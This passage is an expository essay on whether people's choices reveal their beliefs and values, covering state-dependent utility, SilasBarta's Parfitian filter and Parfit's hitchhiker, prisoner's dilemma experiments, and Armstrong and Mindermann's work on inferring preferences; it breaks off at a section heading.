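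Suppose Ann gives "the wine is sound" and "the wine is spoiled" a probability of 1/2 each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Learning nothing new has a desirability of 0. With *A* = 1, *B* = 0, *C* = 1/2 and *D* = 1, the probabilities become 3/4 and 1/4 and the desirabilities become 2/3 and −2. The new numbers fit her whole ranking just as well, as long as nothing in it originally had a desirability of −2 or lower. But they make sound wine three times as likely as spoiled wine, rather than equally likely, and spoiled wine three times as bad as sound wine is good, rather than just as bad.

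The condition *AD* − *BC* > 0 preserves the order of the desirabilities. If Ann would rather learn that Ben had gained than that he had lost, she prefers that news under every pair of probabilities and desirabilities that fits her ranking. So the ranking fully fixes which news she prefers, but only partly fixes her beliefs and the strength of her desires. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, *C* must be zero, and her probabilities are unique. But much of this ranking could never show up in a choice, since nobody can offer Ann a choice between sound and spoiled wine when the wine is already one or the other.

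### Zynda's argument

Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) varies the decision rule along with the beliefs. Suppose Ann's choices fit expected utility with probability *p*, and define her confidence in a proposition as *b* = 9*p* + 1. Her confidence then runs from 1, when she is sure the proposition is false, to 10, when she is sure it is true. If *p* is 0.9 that the wine is sound, her confidence is 9.1 that it is sound and 1.9 that it is spoiled. These add up to 11, but her confidence that it is one or the other is only 10, so *b* does not behave like a probability. Yet she will make the same choices if her decision rule converts each *b* back to *p*, by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, before averaging the utilities.

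Zynda used this to argue that theorems like Savage's can't by themselves show that a rational person's degrees of belief are probabilities. One possible reply is that *b* is just *p* in unusual units. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines when this kind of reply works, and argues that representations that determine the same preferences are not always psychologically equivalent. Zynda's alternative keeps the original utility function, so it doesn't change whom the person seems to like or dislike.

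### Telling Ann what is in the bottle

An observer who wants to separate Ann's attitude from her beliefs can tell her that the wine is sound. Her gain from sending it is then 10*a*. The friend will pay up to 5 coins to send it, and the enemy will pay up to 5 coins to stop it. If *a* turns out to be 0.5, the observer can infer from the earlier price of 4 coins that *p* was 0.9.

This only works if Ann believes what she hears and feels the same about Ben in both choices. It also doesn't show how much a coin matters to her in one state compared with the other, because once she knows whether the wine is sound or spoiled, all her choices are about that state.

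Ann's bets after she receives partial information don't reveal her beliefs either. Suppose she sees a warning label that is twice as likely to appear on spoiled wine. If she started with probabilities of 1/2 for sound and 1/2 for spoiled, she moves to 1/3 and 2/3. The woman who bets exactly as she does, but started with 1/4 and 3/4, moves to 1/7 and 6/7. When we multiply these probabilities by what a coin is worth to each woman in each state, the spoiled state counts six times as much as the sound state for both, so they still bet alike. Tsakas describes a method by Jay Lu (2019) that does identify beliefs, using how often the agent makes each choice under different sources of information. It may therefore need a lot of data.

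### Betting on the contents

The observer can also separate the two states that the bottle combines. Suppose Ann can arrange for Ben to receive 10 coins if the wine is sound and nothing if it is spoiled. This is worth 10*ap* to her, which is 4.5 for the friend and −0.5 for the enemy. As long as she thinks the wine might be sound, *p* is positive, so this value has the same sign as *a* however likely she thinks that is. The observer still has to know that she expects the coins to do Ben good. An enemy who thought Ben was a compulsive gambler might send him money to harm him.

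This bet and the price of the bottle together determine both *a* and *p* if Ann's weight on Ben's payoff is the same in both states, but not if the weight can vary. The friend's choices fit a 0.9 probability that the wine is sound and a weight of 0.5 in both states. They also fit a probability of 0.5 with a weight of 0.9 if the wine is sound and 0.1 if it is spoiled, and she likes Ben in either case.

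Bets that pay Ann herself are riskier evidence, because an observer who misreads her beliefs may then misread her attitude to Ben. Suppose she likes Ben, with a weight of 1, and thinks the wine is sound with probability 0.6. A coin is worth 1 to her if the wine is sound and 3 if it is spoiled, because of the doctor. Paying one coin costs her 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, and sending the bottle is worth 20 × 0.6 − 10 = 2, so she sends it. But she bets her own money like someone who values coins equally in both states and thinks the wine is sound with probability 1/3. An observer who assumes she values coins equally will conclude from those bets that she expected the wine to hurt Ben and sent it out of dislike.

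Even if money is equally valuable in every state, a person's choices may not reveal her beliefs if she has too few bets to choose from. Kubler and Polemarchakis (2015), in *The identification of beliefs from asset demand*, describe an investor whose utility is the logarithm of what she consumes. She can buy only one risky asset and has no other future income. She invests the same fraction of her wealth in it whatever she believes about its return, because her future utility is the logarithm of her holding plus the logarithm of the return. Her beliefs affect only the expected value of the second term, which she can't change. Kubler and Polemarchakis show that if she can also buy a risk-free asset, her beliefs can be identified under some technical conditions, provided that everything she is uncertain about depends on the risky asset's return.

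### Asking Ann what she believes

If Ann has nothing to lose by being honest, she may say what she thinks. But an enemy who wants to look like a friend has a reason to say 0.9. Economists therefore often use a scoring rule to pay people for accuracy. For example, the observer could ask Ann for a probability *r* that the wine is sound, then pay her 100 − 100(1 − *r*)² coins if it is sound and 100 − 100*r*² coins if it is spoiled. If each extra coin is worth the same to her in both states, and the payment outweighs any wish to mislead, she does best by reporting *r* = *p*.

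If a coin is worth *k*₁ to her when the wine is sound and *k*₂ when it is spoiled, her best report is instead

*r* = *pk*₁ / (*pk*₁ + (1 − *p*)*k*₂)

With *p* = 1/2, *k*₁ = 1 and *k*₂ = 3, she reports 1/4, the same wrong probability we would infer from her bets. Tsakas says that almost all methods for eliciting beliefs measure this number. In 1999, Edi Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed methods whose results approach the true belief as the rewards grow without limit, provided the utility of the states themselves is bounded. In practice, these methods require enormous or hypothetical payments.

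Tsakas's solution is to ask about something else that is correlated with the state. In his example, we want to know a woman's beliefs about whether her paralysed husband, who may be receiving an experimental drug, will recover. We can apply the same method, with Tsakas's numbers, to the bottle. Suppose the winemaker tossed a coin to decide whether to add a harmless preservative, and the observer wants to know Ann's probability that wine without it is sound.

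1. The observer asks Ann how likely it is that the wine contains the preservative if it is sound, and how likely if it is spoiled, and rewards accuracy in each case. She answers 0.8 and 0.4.
2. She knows that the overall probability of the preservative is 0.5. If her probability that the wine is sound is *x*, then 0.8*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.5, so *x* is 0.25.
3. She therefore gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to sound wine without the preservative. Half of all bottles have no preservative, so her probability that such a bottle is sound is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

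If Ann paid up to 4 coins to send Ben a bottle without the preservative, she is the enemy. Her answers are reliable even if money is worth more to her in one state than in another, because each question compares possibilities within the same state. The method assumes that she doesn't care about the preservative once she knows whether the wine is sound, that she believes the coin was fair, and that introducing the preservative doesn't change her view of untreated wine. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can sometimes disprove these assumptions but never verify them. He compares them to the assumptions behind instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers look for a variable for which the assumptions are plausible.

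Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, proposed a more direct way to find the utilities. In Baccelli's account, the observer asks Ann to rank lotteries over combinations such as "the wine is sound and I have a coin", with every probability stated. Her answers don't depend on her own beliefs, so they show how much a coin is worth to her in each state. If her answers agree with her real choices within each state, the observer can divide the utilities out of her real choices to find her beliefs. But nobody can choose between a world where the wine is certainly sound and one where it is certainly spoiled. Baccelli concluded in 2015 that any complete solution for an agent who can't influence the state has to use preferences that aren't choices.

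### Letting Ann influence the state

In 1961 Drèze proposed studying agents who can affect which state occurs, as a way to keep relying on choices alone. Economists call this influence moral hazard and usually try to exclude it, because it makes bets harder to interpret. In Drèze's example, an archer who will win $100 for missing a target can miss on purpose.

Suppose Ann decides where to store the bottle before anyone opens it, and both places cost her the same. Wine has a 3/4 chance of staying sound in the cellar and a 1/4 chance in the shed. If she holds a bet that pays when the wine is sound, she puts the bottle in the cellar. If her bet pays when the wine is spoiled, she puts it in the shed. Her choices now involve two sets of probabilities instead of one.

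An observer who tries to explain the same choices with different utility scales will fail. Multiply the value of a coin by *k*₁ in the sound state and *k*₂ in the spoiled state. To keep the products the same, we have to divide the probabilities by *k*₁ and *k*₂, and the results must still add up to 1 for each storage place:

Cellar: 3/(4*k*₁) + 1/(4*k*₂) = 1

Shed: 1/(4*k*₁) + 3/(4*k*₂) = 1

The only solution is *k*₁ = *k*₂ = 1. If Ann could not move the bottle, there would be only one equation in two unknowns, and so infinitely many solutions.

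Baccelli (2019) proves a general version in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. No rival scales exist if there are finitely many such probability sets, each gives every state a positive probability, and at least as many of them are linearly independent as there are states. The proof assumes that Ann's different ways of influencing the state are equally burdensome to her, and that the value of a coin in a given state doesn't depend on which option she chose. Without the second assumption, the observer could rescale the utilities separately for each option, and the original problem would return. Karni later developed models that specify the actions by which the agent affects the state.

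### Baccelli's reappraisal

Baccelli rejects two views that many decision theorists held: that state-dependent utility is an equally serious problem for every theory of belief, and that choices can reveal beliefs only if the agent can influence the state. The two equations for the cellar and the shed require only that Ann evaluates different options with different probabilities. Moving the bottle is one reason she might do so, but there are others.

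For example, suppose Ann can't move the bottle and thinks the probability that the wine is sound could be anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. She follows the maxmin rule, which evaluates each option by whichever of these probabilities makes it look worst. She therefore takes the probability of sound wine to be 1/4 when she evaluates a bet that pays if the wine is sound, and 3/4 when she evaluates a bet that pays if it is spoiled. These are the same two sets of probabilities as before, so there are again no rival utility scales, even though she can't influence the wine. Most alternatives to expected utility can similarly be written with probabilities that vary from option to option. By contrast, choices cannot identify the beliefs of an agent who maximises expected utility with fixed probabilities, who is usually regarded as the model of rationality.

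This qualifies Baccelli's 2015 conclusion, but he doesn't think it rescues revealed preference. The argument still assumes that utility scales do not vary with the option chosen, which no choice can confirm. The range from 1/4 to 3/4 may reflect Ann's dislike of uncertainty as much as her beliefs. Whether choices reveal her beliefs also depends on which decision rule she follows and what those beliefs are, and Baccelli calls this dependence "an admission of failure".

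## Does paying the driver show care for the driver or a different decision rule?

Ann's gift was ambiguous because the observer didn't know what she believed about the wine. We do know what the hitchhiker believes, which is that a perfect predictor rescued him because he was going to pay. His payment is still ambiguous because we don't know how he makes decisions.

### Theories 1a and 1b

In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, SilasBarta compares two explanations for the payment. In Theory 1a, the survivor's utility function gives positive weight to Omega's benefits as well as his own, and he would rather Omega had the cent than keep it himself. In Theory 1b, he cares only about himself, but he is limited to decision rules that would get a person out of the desert. SilasBarta calls the theories observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same observations, and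 prefers 1b because he thinks it assumes less.

SilasBarta used the term "Parfitian filter" for any situation that only agents with the right kind of decision rule get through, and he thought human ancestors had gone through a very long one. In his analogy, natural selection corresponds to Omega. Genes that build neglectful parents tend to die out, so people alive today descend from parents who looked after their children. This suggests a second pair of theories. In 2a, parents' utility functions include their children's welfare. In 2b, parents care only about themselves, but their decision rules are ones that survived natural selection. He wanted to show how closely this kind of self-interest matches behaviour that people praise as moral, and said he didn't mean to insult parents.

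The third pair concerns the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, defecting means confessing and betraying a partner in crime, although both prisoners do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Theory 3a is Yudkowsky's earlier argument that people who imagine themselves in this position don't see the payoffs as the textbook gives them, because they care about their partner and don't want to be a traitor. SilasBarta had agreed, but now proposed Theory 3b, in which the prisoners want only their own freedom and stay silent because their decision rules come from a long history of social and biological filters.

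The case of the parents fits the pattern least well. The hitchhiker's own life depends on whether he is the sort of person who pays, whereas a neglectful mother is already alive and stands to lose descendants. Her existence depended on how her own parents behaved, which is evidence about her behaviour only as far as she takes after them.

### Drescher's links

SilasBarta took much of his explanation of why such a rule makes sense from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. People usually regard an action as a means to a goal because they expect it to help cause the goal. Drescher argues that an action can also be a means to a goal it doesn't cause. In the hitchhiker's case, the traveller's way of making decisions, which he already has when the driver arrives, underlies both the driver's prediction and the payment. If he is going to pay, the driver will have predicted it. Paying is therefore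 linked to the rescue, although it happens afterwards and can't cause it.

SilasBarta illustrates the difference with ice cream. Someone choosing between flavours only has to consider what each choice will cause. But if eating her favourite flavour would shorten a stranger's life, SilasBarta says an ideal agent would also recognise that if she chooses it, other people in her position will probably do the same, for the same reason. According to Drescher, people tend to call an action ethical when the person acting implicitly takes such links into account, and selfish when that person considers only causes and effects.

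Drescher also compares altruism with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a second, smaller prize alone. Many people feel drawn to take just the closed box, even though its contents can no longer change. In a passage that SilasBarta quotes, Drescher speculates that altruistic feelings are a similar response to a non-causal link, and that people who don't recognise them as such experience them as a sense that others deserve to be treated well. If he is right, the traveller can't tell which theory is true of him by examining his feelings, because he might feel warmly towards the driver under either one.

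SilasBarta applied the same idea to experiments that the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene reviewed in his dissertation. The experimenters told people a story in which an act could have none of the usual bad consequences, then asked them to justify their judgement that it was wrong. People stuck to their judgement and said they just knew the act was wrong. Greene considered this poor reasoning. SilasBarta replied that if some good choices have no future benefits, people who make them will have none to point to. He admitted that this doesn't make everyone who appeals to moral principle right.

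### Perplexed's rival account

Perplexed thought ordinary decision theory could explain all three cases. On this account, natural selection gave people a rational or nearly rational decision rule and fine-tuned what they want. The hitchhiker keeps his spoken promise because he dislikes breaking his word. Selection made people bad at lying, good at detecting lies and reluctant to break promises, and adjusted these traits to one another so that the average person does well among other average people. Parents look after their children because they want their children to do well. Prisoners stay silent because their true payoffs include "a hefty penalty for being a rat".

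Experimenters can measure these values in situations without predictors, which is an important advantage of this account. If people dislike breaking promises, for example, there should be some price at which they will break one. Another commenter suggested that keeping promises is more like what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a side constraint, a limit on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Perplexed disagreed, having rarely met anyone who would keep a promise however high the stakes. Perplexed also asked how anyone would discover a person's constraints, since revealed-preference theory is a method for finding utilities.

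Perplexed even offered SilasBarta a better parable. A bee lands on a red flower and transfers pollen before it can tell whether the flower contains nectar, so the flower could save energy by making none. But the other red flowers in the field are its siblings, and if its genes lead it to make no nectar, theirs do the same. After a few empty flowers, the bee moves on to the white ones in the next field, and next year there are no red flowers. Perplexed explained this by kin selection, which William Hamilton described in 1964: a gene can spread by helping relatives who carry copies of it. The parable involves no prediction. For human hitchhikers, Perplexed still preferred the explanation based on promises.

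Perplexed's deeper objection was to choosing as if the choice could affect a prediction already made. Perplexed wanted to model a free choice as the computer scientist Judea Pearl does, by cutting it off from its earlier causes as close to the moment of choosing as possible. The prediction then stays the same whatever the traveller does. Perplexed was happier with a story about a robot stranded with a flat battery. A passing motorist looks up the robot's model number, learns that this model doesn't return favours, and drives on. The important decision there was the designer's, and it affected the motorist's prediction in the ordinary causal way.

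SilasBarta described a traveller who pays without having promised anything. Perplexed's account has trouble with this case, which Perplexed dismissed as unrealistic. Measuring the value of a promise may also be harder than Perplexed supposed. *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2025) describes an experiment by Kvam and colleagues in which participants first decided whether to promise one computer player that they would cooperate, then played a prisoner's dilemma against a different one. When the opponent had a reputation for cooperating, participants cooperated 47% of the time, compared with 40% in later games without promises. They had promised this opponent nothing, so comparing games with and without promises may measure more than the wish to keep one's word.

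### A less accurate driver

Whether Theories 1a and 1b are observationally equivalent depends on what 1b predicts. SilasBarta said in the comments that it didn't matter whether a traveller paid out of honour, gratitude, fear of hell or a taste for giving money to beings like Omega. One commenter complained that this was close to the tautology that the decision rules that get travellers out of the desert are the ones that do. On this reading, 1b covers the traveller who likes the driver, and no test could separate it from 1a.

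In a more definite version of 1b, the traveller adopts whichever policy, paying or refusing, has the higher expected payoff for himself. Let *V* be the value of the rescue to him, *c* the price, and *q* the probability that the driver predicts correctly, which is the same for both policies.

- If he is a payer, the driver rescues him with probability *q*, and he then pays *c*. His expected payoff is *q*(*V* − *c*).
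- If he is a refuser, the driver rescues him only by mistake, with probability 1 − *q*. His expected payoff is (1 − *q*)*V*.

Paying is the better policy if *q*(*V* − *c*) > (1 − *q*)*V*, which we can rearrange as

*c* < *V*(2*q* − 1)/*q*

If the rescue is worth 900 coins to him, the most he will pay is:

| Driver's accuracy | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 100% | 900 |
| 90% | 800 |
| 75% | 600 |
| 60% | 300 |
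| 50% | 0 |

SilasBarta told Perplexed that paying would still be optimal if Omega, the driver, were only 90% or 60% accurate. At a price of one cent, he was right. But if Omega were only 50% accurate, its predictions would be no better than a coin toss, and a self-interested traveller should keep his money.

The traveller in Theory 1a, by contrast, pays in every row of the table if he values each coin the driver gains more than a coin of his own. He pays even a driver who made no prediction. He will also pay more than 900 coins if he has them, unless his concern for the driver weakens as the sums grow.

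Other variants separate the theories further, and can include Perplexed's traveller, who dislikes breaking promises by more than the value of a cent:

| Situation | Likes the driver | Dislikes breaking promises | Self-interested, compares policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor, no promise | Pays | Keeps the cent | Pays |
| Driver who rescues everyone, no promise | Pays | Keeps the cent | Keeps the cent |
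| Driver who rescues everyone, spoken promise | Pays | Pays | Keeps the cent |
| Perfect predictor who rescues only people who will later destroy a cent, and gains nothing by it | Keeps the cent | Keeps the cent | Destroys the cent |

So the two theories are equivalent in SilasBarta's story, where the driver is perfect, the price is tiny and the driver receives the money, but they are not equivalent in general. An observer could tell the theories apart by changing the driver, provided the traveller understood what kind of driver he was dealing with.

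How accurately drivers recognise payers also matters for SilasBarta's claim about evolution. One commenter objected that an organism that only looks like a payer will do better than one that really pays, and that evolution is full of such arms races. Suppose drivers rescue payers with probability *h* and refusers with probability *f*. If a rescue is worth *V*, the highest price worth paying is *V*(*h* − *f*)/*h*. If drivers rescue 90% of payers but also mistakenly rescue 60% of refusers, a rescue worth 900 coins justifies a price of only 300. Selection of this kind therefore favours paying only as long as refusers are bad at hiding that they won't pay.

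### Restoring the equivalence

Someone who wants to keep Theory 1a can respond to these tests by adding values. Suppose the traveller pays up to 800 coins to a driver who is 90% accurate, up to 300 to one who is 60% accurate, and nothing to one who rescues everybody. We could say he has a terminal desire to reward accurate predictors. To match the self-interested traveller exactly, paying would have to be worth *V*(2*q* − 1)/*q* to him. This value would have to double if the rescue became twice as valuable, and fall to zero if the driver was guessing. To match the last row of the table of situations, the desire would also have to cover destroying money that nobody receives. A utility function can contain a term like this, but its formula comes directly from the comparison of policies.

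Theory 1b can be just as flexible. If the traveller pays a driver who rescues everyone, a defender of the theory can say that the traveller's decision rule evolved among people who could read each other's faces, and that he can't switch it off. SilasBarta's wording, in which the survivor is limited to certain rules, allows this. But then the traveller pays even when paying does him no good under both theories, so his behaviour can't be used to test one against the other.

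### Cooperation when the other player's move is unknown

Nobody can put people in front of a perfect predictor, but experimenters can vary what a player knows about an opponent's move. Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) reported that many people defect in the prisoner's dilemma when they know the opponent has defected, and also when they know the opponent has cooperated, but cooperate when they don't know. Busemeyer and Matthews later repeated the experiment. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in both, as Busemeyer and colleagues report them:

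| Experiment | Opponent known to have defected | Opponent known to have cooperated | Opponent's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Busemeyer and Matthews | 9% | 16% | 34% |

The opponent either defects or cooperates. If people who don't know which simply weigh the two possibilities, their rate of cooperation should lie between the rate when they know the opponent defected and the rate when they know the opponent cooperated. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, it was more than twice the higher of those two rates. A quarter of the participants defected whenever they knew the opponent's choice, whichever it was, and cooperated when they didn't know.

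Caring about the opponent's payoff can't explain this pattern. Suppose a player cares about her opponent's payoff, but not enough to cooperate when she knows the opponent has cooperated, or when she knows the opponent has defected. Then defecting has the higher utility in both cases, so it also has the higher expected utility when she doesn't know the opponent's move. This holds for any utility function over the final payoffs, as long as she thinks her own move has no bearing on her opponent's. A wish to return favours can't explain the pattern either, because it should make people most cooperative when they know that the opponent has cooperated.

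Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, drop the assumption about beliefs. Each player cares only about her own payoff, but believes that with probability *m* her opponent will make whatever move she makes, and that with probability 1 − *m* the opponent's move is independent of hers. Suppose two players get 6 coins each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, and that defecting always earns a player 1 coin more than cooperating would against the same move. If the opponent will match her move, she gains 4 coins by cooperating. If the opponent's move is independent, she loses 1. So she cooperates when 4*m* > 1 − *m*, or when *m* is more than 1/5. If she already knows the opponent's move, she defects, because she no longer expects it to depend on hers.

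Her choices also reveal *m*. If the experimenter raises the extra payoff from defecting until she stops cooperating, at *g* coins, then *m* must be *g*/(4 + *g*). Daley and Sadowski regard her belief as a cognitive error, but they note that philosophers known as evidential decision theorists would call her rational. These philosophers think she should treat her own choice as evidence of what a similar person will choose. In these games, someone who makes the error and someone who follows the theory choose the same way.

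As with the hitchhiker, adding a terminal value can produce the same choices as a different decision rule. Daley and Sadowski consider giving each player a "warm glow" from cooperating. In the example, where mutual cooperation pays 4 coins more than mutual defection, a player with *m* = 1/5 behaves like one who gets a glow worth 1 coin. If the difference were 8 coins, the glow would have to be worth 2. It couldn't depend on how tempting defection was, so resisting a strong temptation would feel no better than resisting a tiny one. And in some games where two people want to meet but prefer different places, the glow would have to switch from one place to the other after an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs.

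Daley and Sadowski cite further evidence against the idea that people cooperate out of concern for others. When experimenters made the opponent passive, so that the participant alone decided both payoffs, more people chose the selfish option. If participants had cared about the payoffs themselves, it shouldn't have mattered who decided them. In another experiment, by Morris and others, people cooperated more when they moved before their opponent than when they moved after, even though second movers didn't find out what the first player had done.

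The experiment on the order of moves is also hard to reconcile with Drescher's theory. If two people reason alike, my choice is equally good evidence of yours whether or not you have already chosen. But participants seem to have acted as if they could influence a choice the other player had not yet made. Someone who cooperates only while the other's move is open would keep the cent in SilasBarta's example, because the hitchhiker decides whether to pay after the driver has acted and knows what the driver did.

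This shows that people can cooperate without caring about an opponent's payoff and without the kind of decision rule that Theory 1b describes. It doesn't refute 1b, since Shafir and Tversky's participants had no reason to think that their opponents had predicted them. The pattern may also be fragile. Daley and Sadowski point out that prisoner's dilemmas were only a small share of the games in the experiment, and that there is some evidence that the effect reverses when people play the sequential version repeatedly.

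Some people may cooperate because they haven't thought the problem through. Shafir and Tversky argued that people under uncertainty often fail to consider each possibility in turn. Consistent with this, Busemeyer and colleagues describe two experiments in which Rachel Croson asked some participants to predict their opponent's move before choosing their own. Asking for a prediction reduced cooperation from 77.5% to 55% in the first experiment and from 62.5% to 42.5% in the second. It doesn't give participants a new reason to like their opponent, nor does it change which policy is best. Busemeyer and colleagues favour models that use the mathematics of quantum theory, in which thoughts about the two possible moves interfere with each other.

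### Van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment

*Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023; journal version 2024) uses sequential games, which are closer to the hitchhiker's situation because a second player decides how to respond after a first has acted. Each of the 136 participants at Tilburg University played 18 games with anonymous partners: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it. Participants said what they would do in both roles and then predicted what others would do, with payments for accuracy to encourage honest predictions.

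In one trust game, both players get 30 points if the first player doesn't invest. If the first player invests, the second can give money back or keep it. Giving money back leaves both with 70, while keeping it leaves the second player with 90 and the first with 10. The first player is like the driver, and the second is like the hitchhiker in town. But an anonymous investor can't tell who will give money back, so a self-interested person who compares policies should keep the money. Across the six trust games, participants chose to give money back 33% of the time.

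Van Leeuwen and Alger wanted to know how much of this sort of behaviour comes from concern about the other person's payoff, and how much from a kind of morality they call Kantian. A Kantian player in this sense asks what she would earn if the other person followed the same strategy as she does. This question makes sense because each participant was equally likely to end up in either role. In the main analysis, a player's expected utility is the sum of four terms:

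- (1 − *κ*) × her expected payoff, given what she thinks the other player will do
- −*α* × the amount by which she expects to end up behind the other player
- −*β* × the amount by which she expects to end up ahead
- *κ* × the payoff she would expect if the other player used her own strategy

The parameter *κ* measures Kantian concern. A positive *β* means that she dislikes being ahead, and a negative *β* means that she enjoys it. In the trust game above, a second player whose strategy is to invest when she moves first gives money back if

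60*κ* + 80*β* ≥ 20

Without Kantian concern, she gives money back only if *β* is at least 1/4, which means she dislikes being ahead. If *κ* is 1/3, she gives money back even if she doesn't care whether she is ahead. If *κ* is 1/2, she does so with a *β* as low as −1/8, which means she enjoys being ahead. An observer who left out the Kantian term would conclude that she dislikes being ahead.

To separate the two motives, van Leeuwen and Alger used payoffs that a player doesn't expect to receive. Suppose a first player would give money back if she were second, but is sure that her partner will keep it. In the game above, each player gets 70 points if the second player gives money back. Lowering that figure to 50 shouldn't affect whether she invests if she cares only about the payoffs she expects. But if she has a *κ* of 0.25 and doesn't mind being behind, she invests when the figure is 70 and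 not when it is 50, because she considers what would happen if her partner behaved as she would.

The analysis left out 24 participants whose estimated parameters were extreme. For the other 112, a model with three types of people fitted best by one standard criterion, while another criterion favoured two types. The three types were:

| Type | Share | *α* (dislike of being behind) | *β* (dislike of being ahead) | *κ* (Kantian concern) |
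|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes inequality in both directions | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Dislikes being ahead | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Dislikes being behind | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Every type has some Kantian concern, and adding it to the model clearly improved the fit to the choices already made, but it was much less useful for prediction. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each person's parameters from 17 games and predicted the choice in the remaining one, repeating this for every game. Random guesses would have been right 20.8% of the time.

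| What the model includes | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 48.8% |
| Dislike of being ahead or behind | 55.2% |
| The same, plus Kantian concern | 55.5% |
| The same, plus reciprocity instead of Kantian concern | 59.1% |
| All of these | 58.8% |

Concern about being ahead or behind adds over six percentage points, while Kantian concern adds almost nothing. Van Leeuwen and Alger also chose the best model for each of the 112 people, with a penalty for extra parameters. That model included Kantian concern for only 21 people, and self-interest alone was best for another 21.

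The estimates also depend on what the analyst assumes about risk. The figures above treat each extra point as equally valuable. If extra points matter less the more a person has, as with a logarithmic utility function, the estimated *κ* for the group as a whole doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, and *β* falls from 0.24 to about zero. In the model with two types, about four in ten people appear indifferent to being ahead under the first assumption. Under the logarithmic one, 41% have a *β* of −0.29, which suggests they are spiteful and enjoy being ahead. The logarithmic version fits the choices better, and in the models with one or two types it makes Kantian concern more useful for prediction.

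### A value or a rule

Suppose a player doesn't care about being ahead or behind. Van Leeuwen and Alger's formula for her expected utility then becomes

(1 − *κ*) × her payoff given her prediction + *κ* × her payoff if the other player does the same as she does

Daley and Sadowski's formula is identical, with *m* in place of *κ*. Van Leeuwen and Alger treat the second term as a moral value, whereas Daley and Sadowski treat it as a mistaken belief. An evidential decision theorist could treat it as a sound inference from one's own choice. It could also be part of the decision rule of a self-interested person who gives some weight to the strategy that would be best if everyone in her position adopted it. If *κ* and *m* are equal and the predictions are the same, the choices are the same.

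Van Leeuwen and Alger argue that their moral value is distinct from magical thinking, because a mistaken belief about the other player would show up in the participant's predictions. But these predictions may not fully separate the two. A magical thinker has a different prediction for each move she could make, and participants gave only one set of predictions for each game, after choosing. Nobody asked what they would have expected had they chosen differently, so some of what looks like Kantian concern could be magical thinking.

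Revealing the other player's move is a better test. A magical thinker loses her reason to cooperate once she knows what the other player has done, and so does an evidential decision theorist who reconsiders at that point. A person with enough Kantian concern still cooperates in response to cooperation, because she judges her strategy as a whole. In van Leeuwen and Alger's prisoner's dilemmas, participants chose to cooperate 31% of the time if the first player cooperated and 6% if the first player defected. Both rates are higher than the 16% and 3% that Shafir and Tversky found, although the payoffs and procedures were different. But revealing the move can't show whether the Kantian player has an unusual value or an unusual decision rule, since both versions judge whole strategies by the same formula.

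## What if the agent makes mistakes?

The hitchhiker may have meant to keep the cent and paid by pressing the wrong button. An observer can discover a slip like this by watching him choose again, since he is unlikely to press the wrong button every time. A mistake that someone always makes is harder to discover, because it looks just like a preference.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe an extreme case. A man knows what he desires, and we could even measure his happiness. Yet he always does whatever makes him least happy, perhaps because of a mental problem or because he follows a rule of thumb unrelated to his desires.

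Suppose an agent enjoys tea most, then coffee, then water, but always chooses the available drink he enjoys least. An observer will infer that he likes water best and tea least. His choices are transitive, because reversing a ranking produces another ranking. Observing his choices between lotteries won't reveal the mistake either. Minimising the expected value of his utility function *u* is the same as maximising the expected value of −*u*, so he meets all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

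No rearrangement of the drinks will show that the man would rather have tea, but most mistakes are easier to detect. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone choosing between two candidates takes whichever file is on top of the pile, without considering its contents. An observer could find this out by reversing the pile.

### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function is the step-by-step counterpart of a utility function, and gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and covers everything between wanting and doing, including biases and poor reasoning. A pair (*p*, *R*)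 is compatible with a policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

SilasBarta's two theories of the hitchhiker are pairs of this kind. One combines an ordinary planner with concern for the driver, and the other an unusual planner with pure self-interest. Allowing planners that make mistakes gives us many more pairs to choose from.

Suppose Ann passes Ben's house every day. If he is struggling with heavy shopping, she carries it for him, and otherwise she walks on. The table gives four pairs that produce this policy, with the reward for each thing she could do:

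| What Ann wants | Her planner | Carrying his shopping | Ignoring his shopping | Stopping when he has none | Walking on when he has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's relief, less her own effort | Takes the action with the highest reward | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| The exact opposite | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Nothing | Follows this policy whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
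| To do whatever she does | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first pair, Ann likes Ben, and in the second, she dislikes him but always acts against her own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last two pairs degenerate. They explain nothing about Ann, because one puts her whole policy in the planner and the other puts it in the reward function.

More observations can't help us choose between the four pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and all four fit this knowledge perfectly.

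### No free lunch

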